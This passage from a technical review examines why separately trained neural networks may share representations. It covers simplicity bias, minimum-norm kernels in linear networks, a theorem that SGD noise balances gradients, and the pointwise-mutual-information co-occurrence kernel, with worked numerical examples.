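Much of the direct evidence concerns the function a network computes. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that receive seven bits and answer yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. A network with ten layers of 40 units can represent all of them. Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 10⁸ times, without any training, and recorded which function each network computed. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they estimated each function's complexity, K, from how well its list of 128 answers compresses. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, with a probability that fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ.

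Each function's probability falls as 2⁻ᴷ with its complexity K, but the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. The two exponentials cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the bias were somewhat weaker, with probability falling only as the square root of 2⁻ᴷ, functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

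Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions in networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function, by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They estimated that even then the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But when the true function was simple, these networks, after training on 64 of the 128 inputs, predicted the other 64 much worse than strongly biased networks did. Both kinds did badly on very complex functions. Using wider initial distributions also worsened predictions on two standard image datasets, as expected if the labels follow fairly simple rules.

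This is good evidence that networks favour simple functions, but the bias only narrows the choice to a smaller set. In the seven-bit problem, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the 64 training examples, and 1,000 networks with different random starting weights learned many different functions.

The likely source of the simplicity bias also makes it a weaker explanation for similar hidden layers. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) attributes the high probability of simple functions to the many weight settings that compute each one. Those settings need not share a kernel, so the functions that random weights favour most could also be the ones with the most varied implementations.

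It is also unclear whether larger networks have a stronger simplicity bias, as the hypothesis requires. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) summarises recent work as suggesting that larger models add a further simplicity bias, which helps prevent overfitting. But Mingard and colleagues found that their small networks closely matched calculations for infinitely wide ones, and concluded that size was not an important factor in why such networks generalise at all. The effect of size may also depend on whether a network is made wider or deeper. In tanh networks with widely spread initial weights, extra layers weakened the bias.

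The strength of the bias may also differ between designs. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design, on functions that depend on only a few input bits, such as whether an odd number of those bits are ones. The bias in transformers was so strong that the researchers could construct noisy data sets from which transformers failed to learn. Two designs whose biases differ this much may find different solutions even with the same data.

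### When the simplest fit is a shortcut

The amount of data also affects which solution counts as simplest. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of sending N labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a predictor, at a cost of L bits, and then the information needed to recover the labels from its predictions. Compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities, this second part costs D extra bits per label on average. The best predictor minimises

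L + N·D

Suppose one predictor is simpler and another is more accurate, so that L₁ < L₂ but D₁ > D₂. The second becomes the better choice once N exceeds (L₂ − L₁)/(D₁ − D₂). If the simple predictor takes 100 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while the accurate one takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.05, the accurate one is better beyond 4,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this prediction by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. In one experiment, the digit's colour was an easy clue but less reliable than its shape. Networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had more. In another, a watermark in the last column of pixels was more reliable than the shape, but to use it a network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns. Reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate number of examples, and with more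 examples networks switched to the watermark. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually.

This strongly supports the trade-off, at least in a task with cleanly separated clues. The measure of simplicity, however, depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues estimated L by training networks on data in which only one clue was informative and adding up the extra loss before the networks learned it. "Simple" here means quick to learn for a network of that kind, so a different clue might be simple for another design. Even two networks of the same design could represent different features because one had seen more examples.

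A shared bias can also make models converge on irrelevant features. If most photographs of water birds show water in the background, a network can classify them fairly well from the background alone. Many networks might learn this shortcut, and their representations would then be similar without accurately reflecting the world. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long been hard to solve, on the grounds that they probably use superficial features that will fail elsewhere.

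More generally, a preference for simplicity cannot guarantee the truth. For any computable rule that gives probabilities for the next bit of a sequence, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a bit to which the rule gives a probability of at most one half. This argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) uses a generalised version against a well-known proposal for a universal predictor that favours short programs, and also questions whether that proposal provides a foundation for Occam's razor. A simplicity bias helps when the world is simple in the same sense, and relying on the bias assumes that it is.

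### One function, many hidden layers

Even if two networks compute exactly the same simple function, their hidden layers can differ. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out precisely how for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. The first layer maps an input x to a hidden vector W₁x, and the second maps that to the output W₂W₁x. Because the second layer can undo any invertible matrix Q applied by the first, the weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ give the same function as W₁ and W₂. If the columns of X are the training inputs, the kernel changes from XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X, which is generally different unless Q is a rotation.

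For example, if both weight matrices are the 2 × 2 identity, the network returns its input. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have hidden vectors with a dot product of 0. If Q adds the second coordinate to the first, the hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a dot product of 1. The new second layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so the output doesn't change.

Braun and colleagues show how far this freedom goes with a network that learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy. Each item's input is a random vector, and the 31 outputs indicate, for instance, that a pea is alive and is a plant but not an animal. Braun and colleagues found weights that solve the task optimally and produce hidden activations that form a picture of an elephant. This network's kernel has plenty of structure, but none of it reflects the hierarchy.

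### What small norms determine

Requiring small weights or a small representation removes most of this freedom. Let W = W₂W₁ be the map the whole network computes, and let Ŷ = WX be its outputs on the training inputs. These outputs are the same for every optimal network. We write ‖·‖² for the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the power ½ for the matrix square root, which is the symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues whose square is the matrix in brackets. Among all networks with the lowest possible training error, Braun and colleagues distinguish those in the table, which gives their formulas in an equivalent form.

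| Further quantity that the network minimises | Kernel on the training inputs |
|---|---|
| None | Almost arbitrary |
| The whole map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Hidden vectors and readout weights, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique: (ŶᵀŶ)^½ |
| All the weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique: Xᵀ(WᵀW)^½X |

To see where the last formula comes from, decompose W into a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation. This is the singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ. The two layers have to share each stretch s, with a factor a in the first layer and b in the second such that ab = s. The sum a² + b² is smallest when both factors equal √s. In matrix form this gives

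W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ

where R can be any matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The kernel is then XᵀV√S RᵀR√S VᵀX. Because RᵀR = I, the arbitrary matrix cancels, leaving XᵀVSVᵀX, which equals the formula in the table.

Applying the same reasoning to a decomposition of Ŷ instead of W gives the smallest-representation kernel. With Ŷ = MNOᵀ, the hidden vectors are R√N Oᵀ and their kernel is ONOᵀ, the square root of ŶᵀŶ. The sum must include the readout weights, because otherwise the hidden vectors could shrink towards zero while those weights grew to compensate.

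In both cases the hidden vectors are unique up to a rotation, so distances and neighbours are identical across networks, but individual units need not match. In the hierarchy task, the hidden activations of such networks looked unstructured, while the smallest-representation kernel clearly showed which items were closely related. Two networks with the same smallest-representation kernel may still compute different functions, because rotating all the target outputs changes the function but leaves ŶᵀŶ the same.

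The two unique kernels respond differently to a change in how the inputs are encoded. Suppose an invertible matrix T replaces the inputs X with TX, while the targets stay the same. In the formulas of Braun and colleagues, the fitted outputs are Ŷ = YCCᵀ, where Y holds the targets and CCᵀ projects onto the space spanned by the rows of X. The rows of TX span the same space, so Ŷ does not change. The smallest-representation kernel depends on nothing else and therefore stays exactly the same. For the smallest-weight network, if the inputs span the whole input space, the map becomes WT⁻¹ and the kernel becomes

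XᵀTᵀ((WT⁻¹)ᵀWT⁻¹)^½TX

in which T does not generally cancel.

The difference can change which inputs are neighbours. Suppose the three points from the earlier example, p = (0, 0), q = (1, 0) and r = (0, 2), are both inputs and targets. Up to a rotation, the smallest-weight network has hidden vectors at the same three positions, so p's nearest neighbour is q. If the first input coordinate is multiplied by 16 and the targets stay the same, the network has to shrink that coordinate by a factor of 16. The smallest weights split this equally between the layers, scaling the coordinate by 1/4 in each. In the hidden layer, q is then at distance 16 × 1/4 = 4 from p, while r is still at distance 2, so r becomes p's nearest neighbour. In the smallest-representation network, q is at distance 1 from p and r is at distance √2 with either input encoding, so q remains the nearest neighbour.

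If two kinds of data were invertible linear recodings of each other, networks with the smallest representations would have the same kernel for both. Networks with the smallest weights generally would not, unless each encoding had uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, in which case the two kinds of solution would be the same up to a common scale. Weight decay, the most common explicit regulariser, penalises large weights, so it favours the solution that depends on the encoding.

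Neither formula contains the number of hidden units. Once the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output, adding units does not change the kernel of a minimum-norm network. Small norms can therefore prevent extra width from causing disagreement, but they do not explain why agreement rose with width in the experiments by Roeder and colleagues (2021), which Huh and colleagues cite. In this linear model, any further rise would have to come from closer agreement between the outputs.

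The type of solution also affects the scores used to compare networks. Braun and colleagues moved the weights of small networks at random among optimal solutions, then used a linear map to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended mainly on which norms the networks minimised, and much less on whether they computed the same function. Correlations between the distance tables of minimum-norm networks stayed constant, while correlations involving other networks fluctuated. Even when they computed the same function, the smallest-weight and smallest-representation networks did not match perfectly.

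### What different kinds of noise select

A network might end up with small norms because they bring some practical advantage, such as accuracy on new data or resistance to noise. Braun and colleagues calculated which advantages would favour small norms. Accuracy on new data would not, because the error depends only on the product W₂W₁, so a network whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant can generalise as well as any other.

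Resistance to noisy inputs does not select a particular hidden layer either. Independent noise of variance σ² in each input coordinate increases the expected loss by (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖². Minimising this increase selects a particular function, but the increase again depends only on the product of the two layers.

Noise in the weights is different. Add random matrices E₁ and E₂ to the two layers, and the output for an input x changes by

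W₂E₁x + E₂W₁x + E₂E₁x

The size of the first term depends on the readout weights, and the size of the second depends on the hidden vector. Large hidden activations amplify errors in the second layer, and large readout weights amplify errors in the first. With suitably scaled noise and P training examples, Braun and colleagues obtain an expected loss of

(1/2P)(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c)

where c is the same for every optimal network. The minimum is exactly the smallest-representation solution. To produce an output of 1, for example, a network can multiply a hidden activation of 1 by a weight of 1, which contributes 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum. It can also multiply an activation of 10 by a weight of 0.1, which contributes 100.01.

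Robustness to noise in the weights therefore leads to a unique kernel, while robustness to noise in the inputs and good generalisation do not. The analysis compares finished networks and makes no assumption about how training finds them. Braun and colleagues suggest that regularisation or an implicit tendency of training might push networks towards robustness. Another candidate is the random sampling of examples during training, which makes each weight update noisy. Braun and colleagues regard any such pressure as a bias of particular systems rather than a general principle.

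To test whether nonlinear networks behave similarly, Braun and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units that output zero for any negative input. The researchers then changed one network's weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. Even changes that preserved every output exactly could produce a kernel unrelated to the task.

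Another experiment compared eight trained networks with versions that had the same outputs but different hidden layers. One version had rescaled units, another had extra units with no effect on the output, and a third had duplicates of existing units. All three were more sensitive than the originals to noise in the weights, although duplication did less harm because the errors of the copies partly averaged out. Only a fourth version, whose first layer also responded to input directions absent from the training data, was more sensitive to noise in the inputs. With almost no noise, all versions did equally well on new images.

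These results match the linear theory on the freedom of the hidden layer and the effects of noise. They leave open whether the uniqueness result also extends to nonlinear networks, so that two separately trained networks with minimal norms would have the same kernel. The experiments compare each trained network with altered copies of itself, and nobody has a complete description of the optimal weights of general nonlinear networks, even those with two layers.

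## Noise in stochastic gradient descent as a cause of agreement

Braun and colleagues showed that requiring networks to resist noise in their weights would single out one kernel, but they did not show that ordinary training favours such resistance. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, argue that stochastic gradient descent does favour it. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, give the underlying theory and the experiments. On their account, random training steps of finite size push every network towards the same one of many equally good solutions, so agreement needs neither many tasks nor large models.

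### How finite steps penalise large gradients

The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient g of the loss on that batch, changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate, and repeats with a new batch. With infinitely small steps, the weights would follow a smooth downhill path called gradient flow. Real steps leave this path because they are straight and have finite length.

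Ziyin and colleagues describe the jumps as smooth motion on a slightly different loss. Following the flow for a time η changes the weights by −ηg + (η²/2)Jg, up to smaller terms, where J is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss. An SGD step lacks the second term. Adding (η/4)‖g‖² to the loss cancels that term, because the gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Jg. Take the loss θ²/2 with η = 0.1. One step multiplies θ by 0.9, the flow on the original loss multiplies it by 0.9048, and the flow on the corrected loss by 0.9003. Averaged over batches, the corrected loss is

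L(θ) + (η/4) E‖g‖²

At an optimum of L, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of single batches are not, unless the network fits every example exactly. The penalty at that point measures how widely the batch gradients vary. By analogy with thermodynamics, Ziyin and colleagues call the penalty an entropy and its effect on the weights an entropic force. The force is weak, so it matters most among solutions with the same loss. They also found signs of it in an ordinary image classifier. When they cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 during training, the gradients grew, as expected if the larger learning rate had been keeping them small.

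### Two weights with a fixed product

The smallest example is a network that computes w₂w₁x, with labels y = 4x + ε. The label noise ε has mean zero and is independent of x, and both have variance 1. Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 4 fits equally well. At these weights, the gradient of the squared error is −2εw₂x for w₁ and −2εw₁x for w₂, so their expected squares are 4w₂² and 4w₁².

At w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 4, the two terms are 64 and 4, which add up to 68. Multiplying w₁ by s and dividing w₂ by s preserves the product and changes the terms to 64/s² and 4s². Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at s = 2. Both weights are then 2, and the sum is 16 + 16 = 32. Only one of the infinitely many solutions therefore minimizes the penalty, apart from a change of sign in both weights.

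In this tiny network, balanced gradients imply balanced weights, which weight decay also favours. Once layers have several units, balanced gradients no longer imply balanced weights.

### The theorem for two views of the same data

Ziyin and Chuang study what they call an embedded deep linear network. For an underlying data point x, its output is

M_out W_D ⋯ W₁ M_in Z x

Training changes only the matrices W₁ to W_D. The fixed invertible matrices M_in and M_out stand for the rest of a larger network, and the invertible matrix Z stands for the view, or modality, in which the network receives the data. Two networks A and B may differ in M_in, M_out, Z, depth, width and starting weights. They share the targets y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and the noise ε is independent of x and affects every output direction. Each layer needs at least as many units as the rank of V, which is the number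 of independent directions in V's output.

As η shrinks to zero, the minima of the penalised loss become the optima of L with the smallest expected squared gradient. The theorem states that at any such minimum, every hidden layer of A matches every hidden layer of B up to a rotation and a common scale:

h_A(x) = c₀ R h_B(x) for every x

The two networks therefore give each input exactly the same neighbours, though individual units need not match. The result also applies to layers at different depths, so the hidden layers within one network match each other too.

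### Why the view drops out

As in Braun and colleagues' networks, inserting a matrix and its inverse between two layers doesn't change the output. In the proof, the changed layers are e^(λT)Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊₁e^(−λT), for any matrix T and number λ, which generalises the factor s above.

The gradients do change along this family. For a symmetric T, the gradient for Wᵢ acquires a factor e^(−λT) and the gradient for Wᵢ₊₁ a factor e^(λT). The expected squared gradient is then a sum of rising and falling exponentials in λ, so it has a single minimum wherever it varies at all. Write Gᵢ for the gradient with respect to Wᵢ, arranged as a matrix. Setting the derivative to zero for every symmetric T gives the balance condition

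E[GᵢGᵢᵀ] = E[Gᵢ₊₁ᵀGᵢ₊₁]

The next step translates this into a condition on the hidden layer h between the two matrices. Let h = Hx, where H collects everything before that layer, including the view Z, and let the output be Bh, where B collects everything after it. A perfect fit means BH = V. By the chain rule, Gᵢ is the gradient with respect to h times the layer's input, and Gᵢ₊₁ is a later gradient times h. At the optimum the only remaining error is ε. Because ε is independent of x, each expectation splits into a part that depends on the noise and a part that depends on the data. The balance becomes

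HΣₓHᵀ = c BᵀΣ_εB

where Σₓ and Σ_ε are the covariance matrices of x and ε, with x centred at zero, and c is a positive number. Neither Z nor the fixed matrices appear separately, except inside c. Together with BH = V, this equation determines H up to a rotation. With P = Σ_ε^½VΣₓ^½, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = √c · xᵀΣₓ^(−½)(PᵀP)^½Σₓ^(−½)x′

Apart from the scale √c, every term depends only on the data and the targets. The same two equations hold for every hidden layer of every such network, which proves the theorem.

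The earlier three-point example shows the contrast with weight decay. In the smallest-weight network, multiplying the first input coordinate by 16 changed p's nearest neighbour from q to r. If the inputs as a whole and the label noise each have uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, then under balanced gradients q is about 3.4 from p and r is about 6.7 from p, so q remains the nearest neighbour.

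When the label noise is uncorrelated and equal in all output directions, the formula reduces to Braun and colleagues' smallest-representation kernel, up to scale. So in this linear setting, SGD provides the pressure toward that kernel that was missing from their analysis.

### What the networks agree about

Ziyin and Chuang stress that multitasking, capacity and simplicity play no part in their mechanism. One task is enough, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so neither capacity nor the simplicity of that function can explain why training favors one of them. They are right about why the networks agree, but the representation the networks agree on still depends on the task, because V and the label noise both enter the kernel. The hidden layers discard any direction of x that V maps to zero, and adding another task could restore it.

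The dependence on noise limits how far the theorem supports the Platonic claim. Suppose the task is to reproduce two uncorrelated input coordinates of equal variance, and the label noise has variance 16 for the first and 1 for the second. The shared hidden layer then stretches the first axis to twice the length of the second. Two networks would agree perfectly on this layout, even though the stretching comes from label noise and doesn't reflect anything in x.

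Ziyin and colleagues show that a network narrower than the rank of V keeps only the directions with the largest singular values of P. If those singular values are 3, 2 and 1, a network of width 2 has a kernel whose cosine similarity with the full kernel is √(13/14), or about 0.96. With width 1, the similarity is 0.80. Widening the network beyond the rank of V does not increase agreement, so the theorem does not predict a steady rise with size.

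### How the result breaks

Ziyin and Chuang list six departures that destroy perfect alignment, and add input-dependent errors in a footnote. Several are routine in practice.

| Departure | Effect on the hidden layers | In ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | They depend on the view Z | Common |
| Gradient flow | They depend on the starting weights | Never exact, but small learning rates and short runs come close |
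| Transformed targets | The kernel changes, except under a rotation or common scaling | Usual when objectives differ |
| A saddle point or local minimum | At a saddle, they miss some directions of V | Hard to rule out |
| Features present in only one view | They differ if the labels depend on those features | Usual for images and captions |
| Edge of stability | Training cannot reach the shared solution | Common |
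| Errors that depend on the input | The expectations in the proof no longer split | Usual |

Weight decay balances the sizes of the weights, while SGD noise balances the gradients. With both, a network settles between the two conditions, at a point that depends on the learning rate relative to the strength of the decay. Gradient flow balances neither. It preserves the difference Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ − WᵢWᵢᵀ exactly, so a mismatch between layers at the start of training remains at the end.

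Training with learning rate η becomes unstable when the largest curvature of the loss exceeds about 2/η, a limit called the edge of stability. The curvature often rises towards this limit during training and then stays near it. The curvature around the shared solution depends on the view, although the solution itself does not. If Z stretches some directions far more than others, this curvature can be arbitrarily large, and SGD with learning rate η cannot settle at the solution once the curvature exceeds the limit.

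The proof assumes that errors are independent of the input, which is probably the hardest assumption to satisfy in language models because uncertainty about the next word varies with the context. Ziyin and colleagues note that words differ greatly in how predictable they are. Large errors therefore tend to occur on particular inputs, and the balance condition weights those inputs in a way that depends on the view.

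The argument also fails in the opposite case, where there is no training error. A network that fits every training example exactly has zero gradient on every batch, so the penalty is zero for all such solutions and doesn't favor any of them over the others.

### Experiments on linear and tanh networks

To test the theorem, Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks, with 128 units in each hidden layer, on images of handwritten digits. One network in each pair received the images multiplied by a random matrix. They measured alignment as the cosine similarity between the two kernels on test images. Every layer of one network became almost perfectly aligned with every layer of the other, in both linear and tanh networks. Alignment with the input images was much weaker, so the networks had not simply copied the geometry of the pixels.

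The theorem doesn't cover the tanh networks or the way they were trained. They were trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, whereas the theorem assumes one learning rate for all weights. Ziyin and colleagues point out that Adam's penalty would break even the rotational freedom that SGD leaves intact. The experiment therefore shows alignment under the conditions of interest but doesn't confirm that the penalty the theorem relies on produced it.

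Smaller experiments used both SGD and Adam to train networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, linear or ReLU (units that output zero for negative inputs), on labels generated by another network. Alignment did not depend on batch size. This fits the theory, because at an optimum a larger batch weakens the whole penalty without moving its minimum. Alignment disappeared under strong weight decay, as the theory predicts for networks with different views. During training, alignment followed the fall in the expected squared gradient more closely than the fall in the loss. These experiments test the mechanism better than the same paper's comparison of two pretrained vision transformers, because every theory of convergence predicts the clear alignment found between the transformers' layers.

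### How far the result reaches

Images and captions are not invertible linear views of each other, because a caption omits most of what a photograph shows and no matrix turns pixels into words. Ziyin and Chuang suggest treating M_in as a linear approximation to nonlinear layers around a typical input, which might cover small variations within one kind of scene. Their theorem also requires shared targets, whereas the vision and language models that Huh and colleagues compared had different targets. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) describe the theorem as the closest earlier proof they know of, but note that before their own work there was no proof for the self-supervised objectives used in practice.

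Nonlinear units also remove most of the freedom the proof relies on. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) examined the known ways to change the weights of a network with one nonlinear hidden layer without changing its function. All of them add, duplicate or rescale features in the hidden activations, and none can apply an arbitrary invertible matrix to those activations. For ReLU networks, Ziyin and colleagues therefore prove a weaker balance, between the gradients of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. This balance can set a unit's scale but does not determine which feature it computes. The full matrix condition does hold inside the attention layers of transformers, where two weight matrices affect the loss only through their product. It constrains those two matrices but does not determine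 the layer's output activations.

A later theorem shows that SGD can select a kernel even where the noise penalty cannot. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network to reproduce a linear function of random inputs, with no label noise. With four or more hidden units there are infinitely many exact fits, and SGD started at any of them never moves. But they prove that if the starting weights are small enough, every unit turns towards the target function's direction or the opposite one. The units turn early in training, while the network's output is still close to zero and the target alone drives the weights.

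The starting weights determine how much each unit contributes. In 20 runs at each of three widths, the predicted and observed contributions had a correlation of at least 0.948 on a logarithmic scale. The kernel is the same in all these cases, up to scale, because units that point the same way respond alike and their total strength is fixed. Small starting weights are thus enough to explain the agreement here, without the penalty. Tsikouras and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for larger starting weights and richer targets.

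Evidence on whether noise increases agreement in practice is mixed. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that noise makes linear networks less dependent on their starting weights. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) found that larger batches or smaller learning rates, both of which weaken the penalty, made trained image classifiers more similar. This result is evidence against noise as the main cause of agreement, but it is only indirect evidence about kernels because the study mainly examined how far the loss rises between two models' weights.

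*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using image networks that end in two successive linear maps. With 250,000 training examples and weight decay on both maps, the representation between them agreed in all 96 pairs of networks. Without weight decay, 39 pairs fell within the tolerance on one measure and 45 on centred kernel alignment. Making the starting weights ten times smaller raised these counts to 58 and 79. Either noise alone was not enough in most pairs, or training ended before its weak effect was complete. The benefit of weight decay is compatible with Ziyin and Chuang's theorem, because weight decay harms agreement when two networks receive differently encoded inputs but can help when the encoding is the same.

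Large language models are not even trained with the algorithm in the theorem. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that Adam and the newer Muon consistently outperform plain SGD on these models, for reasons nobody yet understands. The theorem also predicts that every hidden layer should match every other. If that were true of real models, Huh and colleagues would have gained nothing by searching for the best pair of layers. Ziyin and Chuang would attribute the low alignment scores of real models to the departures on their list. But they have not calculated how much alignment should remain in a real model despite those departures, so the observed scores cannot yet test their explanation.

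## The co-occurrence kernel: similarity as a record of what appears together

Ziyin and Chuang's theorem requires shared targets, but Huh and colleagues make a mathematical argument that doesn't. They start from the data and derive the similarities that a certain kind of learner must arrive at. Such a learner represents two inputs as similar if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Photographs and sentences that report the same events should show the same patterns of co-occurrence, so learners trained on either should end up with the same similarities. Huh and colleagues present this as one candidate for the representation that models converge on, and say that other assumptions could lead to different representations.

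### From sorting pairs to a kernel

Their idealised world is a sequence of discrete events, each a world state z, and the whole sequence is drawn from some probability distribution P(Z). A modality is a function that turns each state into an observation, such as an image or a sentence. This function is deterministic and one-to-one, so a state always produces the same observation and no two states produce the same one.

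Two observations a and b co-occur if they fall within a fixed time window of each other. P(a, b) is the probability that a random pair from within a window consists of a and b, and P(a) is the overall probability of a. The learner trains on positive pairs, which come from within a window, and negative pairs, which are two observations drawn independently at random. It must tell the two kinds apart using only the dot product ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ as its score.

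Let s be the share of positive pairs. Of all the pairs the learner sees, a fraction s·P(a, b) are positive pairs made up of a and b, and a fraction (1 − s)·P(a)P(b) are negative pairs made up of a and b. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that such a pair is positive. The standard loss for this task is lowest when the score equals the logarithm of the true odds, so for an optimal learner

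⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log [s / (1 − s)]

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is zero if they co-occur as often as expected by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair.

In another common version, the learner receives an observation a, its true partner and several random observations, and must pick out the partner. Only differences between scores matter, so adding any number c(a) to all the scores for a given a makes no difference. But PMI and dot products are both symmetric in a and b, so c(a) must be the same for every a, and the kernel is again PMI plus a constant. Many methods also divide the scores by a number called the temperature, which rescales the kernel.

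The core of this calculation predates the Platonic hypothesis by ten years. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) analysed a version of word2vec, which learns word vectors by distinguishing pairs of nearby words from random pairs. With k random pairs for every real one, they found that the optimal dot product is PMI − log k, which is the formula above with s = 1/(k + 1). Word2vec gives each word two vectors, one for when it is at the centre of a window and one for when it is context, and each dot product combines a centre vector with a context vector.

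What Huh and colleagues add is the step from one modality to another. Let x_a be the image and y_a the sentence that state z_a produces. Since no other state produces x_a, the image appears exactly when z_a occurs, and the same holds for the sentence. All three therefore have the same co-occurrence probabilities and the same PMI:

⟨f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)⟩ − c_X = PMI(z_a, z_b) = ⟨f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)⟩ − c_Y

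The two constants may differ, but they drop out of the distances, because

‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = PMI(a, a) + PMI(b, b) − 2·PMI(a, b)

So once each set of vectors is centred on its own average, the two sets differ only by a rotation, and by a common scale if the temperatures are different. This result is much stronger than the multitask argument's, and *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that it is also stronger than nearest-neighbour scores can test.

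### Four scenes in a seaside town

Suppose a camera moves back and forth between a beach and a street while the weather changes slowly. There are four equally common states: sunny beach, sunny street, rainy beach and rainy street. Two photographs taken within the same time window show the same weather 80% of the time, but knowing the place in one doesn't help predict the place in the other.

| Pair of scenes | Probability of each pair | Chance | PMI | PMI + 0.223 |
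|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weather (8 ordered pairs, including each scene with itself) | 0.10 | 0.0625 | 0.470 | 0.693 |
| Different weather (8 ordered pairs) | 0.025 | 0.0625 | −0.916 | −0.693 |

No four vectors have these PMI values as their dot products. The sixteen dot products among four vectors add up to the squared length of the vectors' sum, so their total cannot be negative, but the sixteen PMI values add up to −3.57. Equivalently, the PMI table has eigenvalues 2.77, 0, 0 and −0.89, and a table of dot products never has a negative eigenvalue.

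Adding a constant to every entry solves the problem. The smallest constant that works is 3.57/16, or 0.223. A single coordinate, equal to 0.833 for the two sunny scenes and −0.833 for the two rainy ones, then reproduces the whole kernel.

Not every learner can choose this constant freely. In the version that classifies single pairs as positive or negative, the constant is log [s/(1 − s)], where s is the fraction of pairs that are positive. It reaches 0.223 only if s is at least 5/9, and using several negative pairs for each positive one, as word2vec often does, lowers it. A learner that picks the partner from a list can choose any constant, so it can reach the optimum.

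The sunny beach and the sunny street get the same vector, although the camera distinguishes them perfectly, because the kernel depends only on co-occurrence and the two co-occur equally often with everything. Even in this ideal world, two models can agree exactly while neither represents whether the scene is a beach or a street. The derivation guarantees that models agree about a statistic of the world, but the world state may not be recoverable from that statistic.

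### The shared distribution is an assumption

The image and text kernels are equal because Huh and colleagues assume that both modalities observe sequences with the same distribution P(Z). One-to-one observation alone would not make them equal, since a one-to-one function only transfers a distribution from states to observations.

Suppose the text about the seaside town comes from a guidebook that describes one place at a time, in sun and in rain. Each of the four scenes still has its own sentence and is still equally common, but sentences about the same place now co-occur with probability 0.10 per pair, and sentences about different places with probability 0.025. The language model gives one vector to the two beach scenes and the opposite vector to the two street scenes. The nearest neighbour of the sunny beach is therefore the rainy beach in the language model, while in the vision model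 it is the sunny street. The mutual nearest-neighbour score for k = 1 is 0, compared with 1/3 by chance, and centred kernel alignment is also 0, even though both models are optimal and neither modality loses any information.

The length of the window matters too, even when both modalities record the same sequence of events. Suppose the pairs in the table come from successive photographs, and the weather in each photograph depends only on the weather in the one before. If the text learner also pairs moments two steps apart, PMI falls to 0.392 for scenes with the same weather and rises to −0.654 for scenes with different weather. In this town, that only shrinks the coordinates from ±0.833 to ±0.723. The effect is larger where several things change at different speeds. If people stay in one place for minutes and the weather lasts for days, a short window groups scenes by both place and weather,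 while a long window groups them mostly by weather.

The negative pairs must follow the same rule. Word2vec draws its random context words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, which makes rare words more common among the negatives than in the text. Levy and Goldberg note that this modifies the PMI formula. Compared with ordinary PMI, the change lowers a context word's optimal scores by 2.3 more than those of a word 10,000 times as common.

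Real images and texts satisfy none of these conditions exactly, and captions that omit part of the scene also break the one-to-one assumption. A shared kernel is therefore a reasonable prediction only to the extent that things photographed together are also written about together.

### Similarities that no vectors can have

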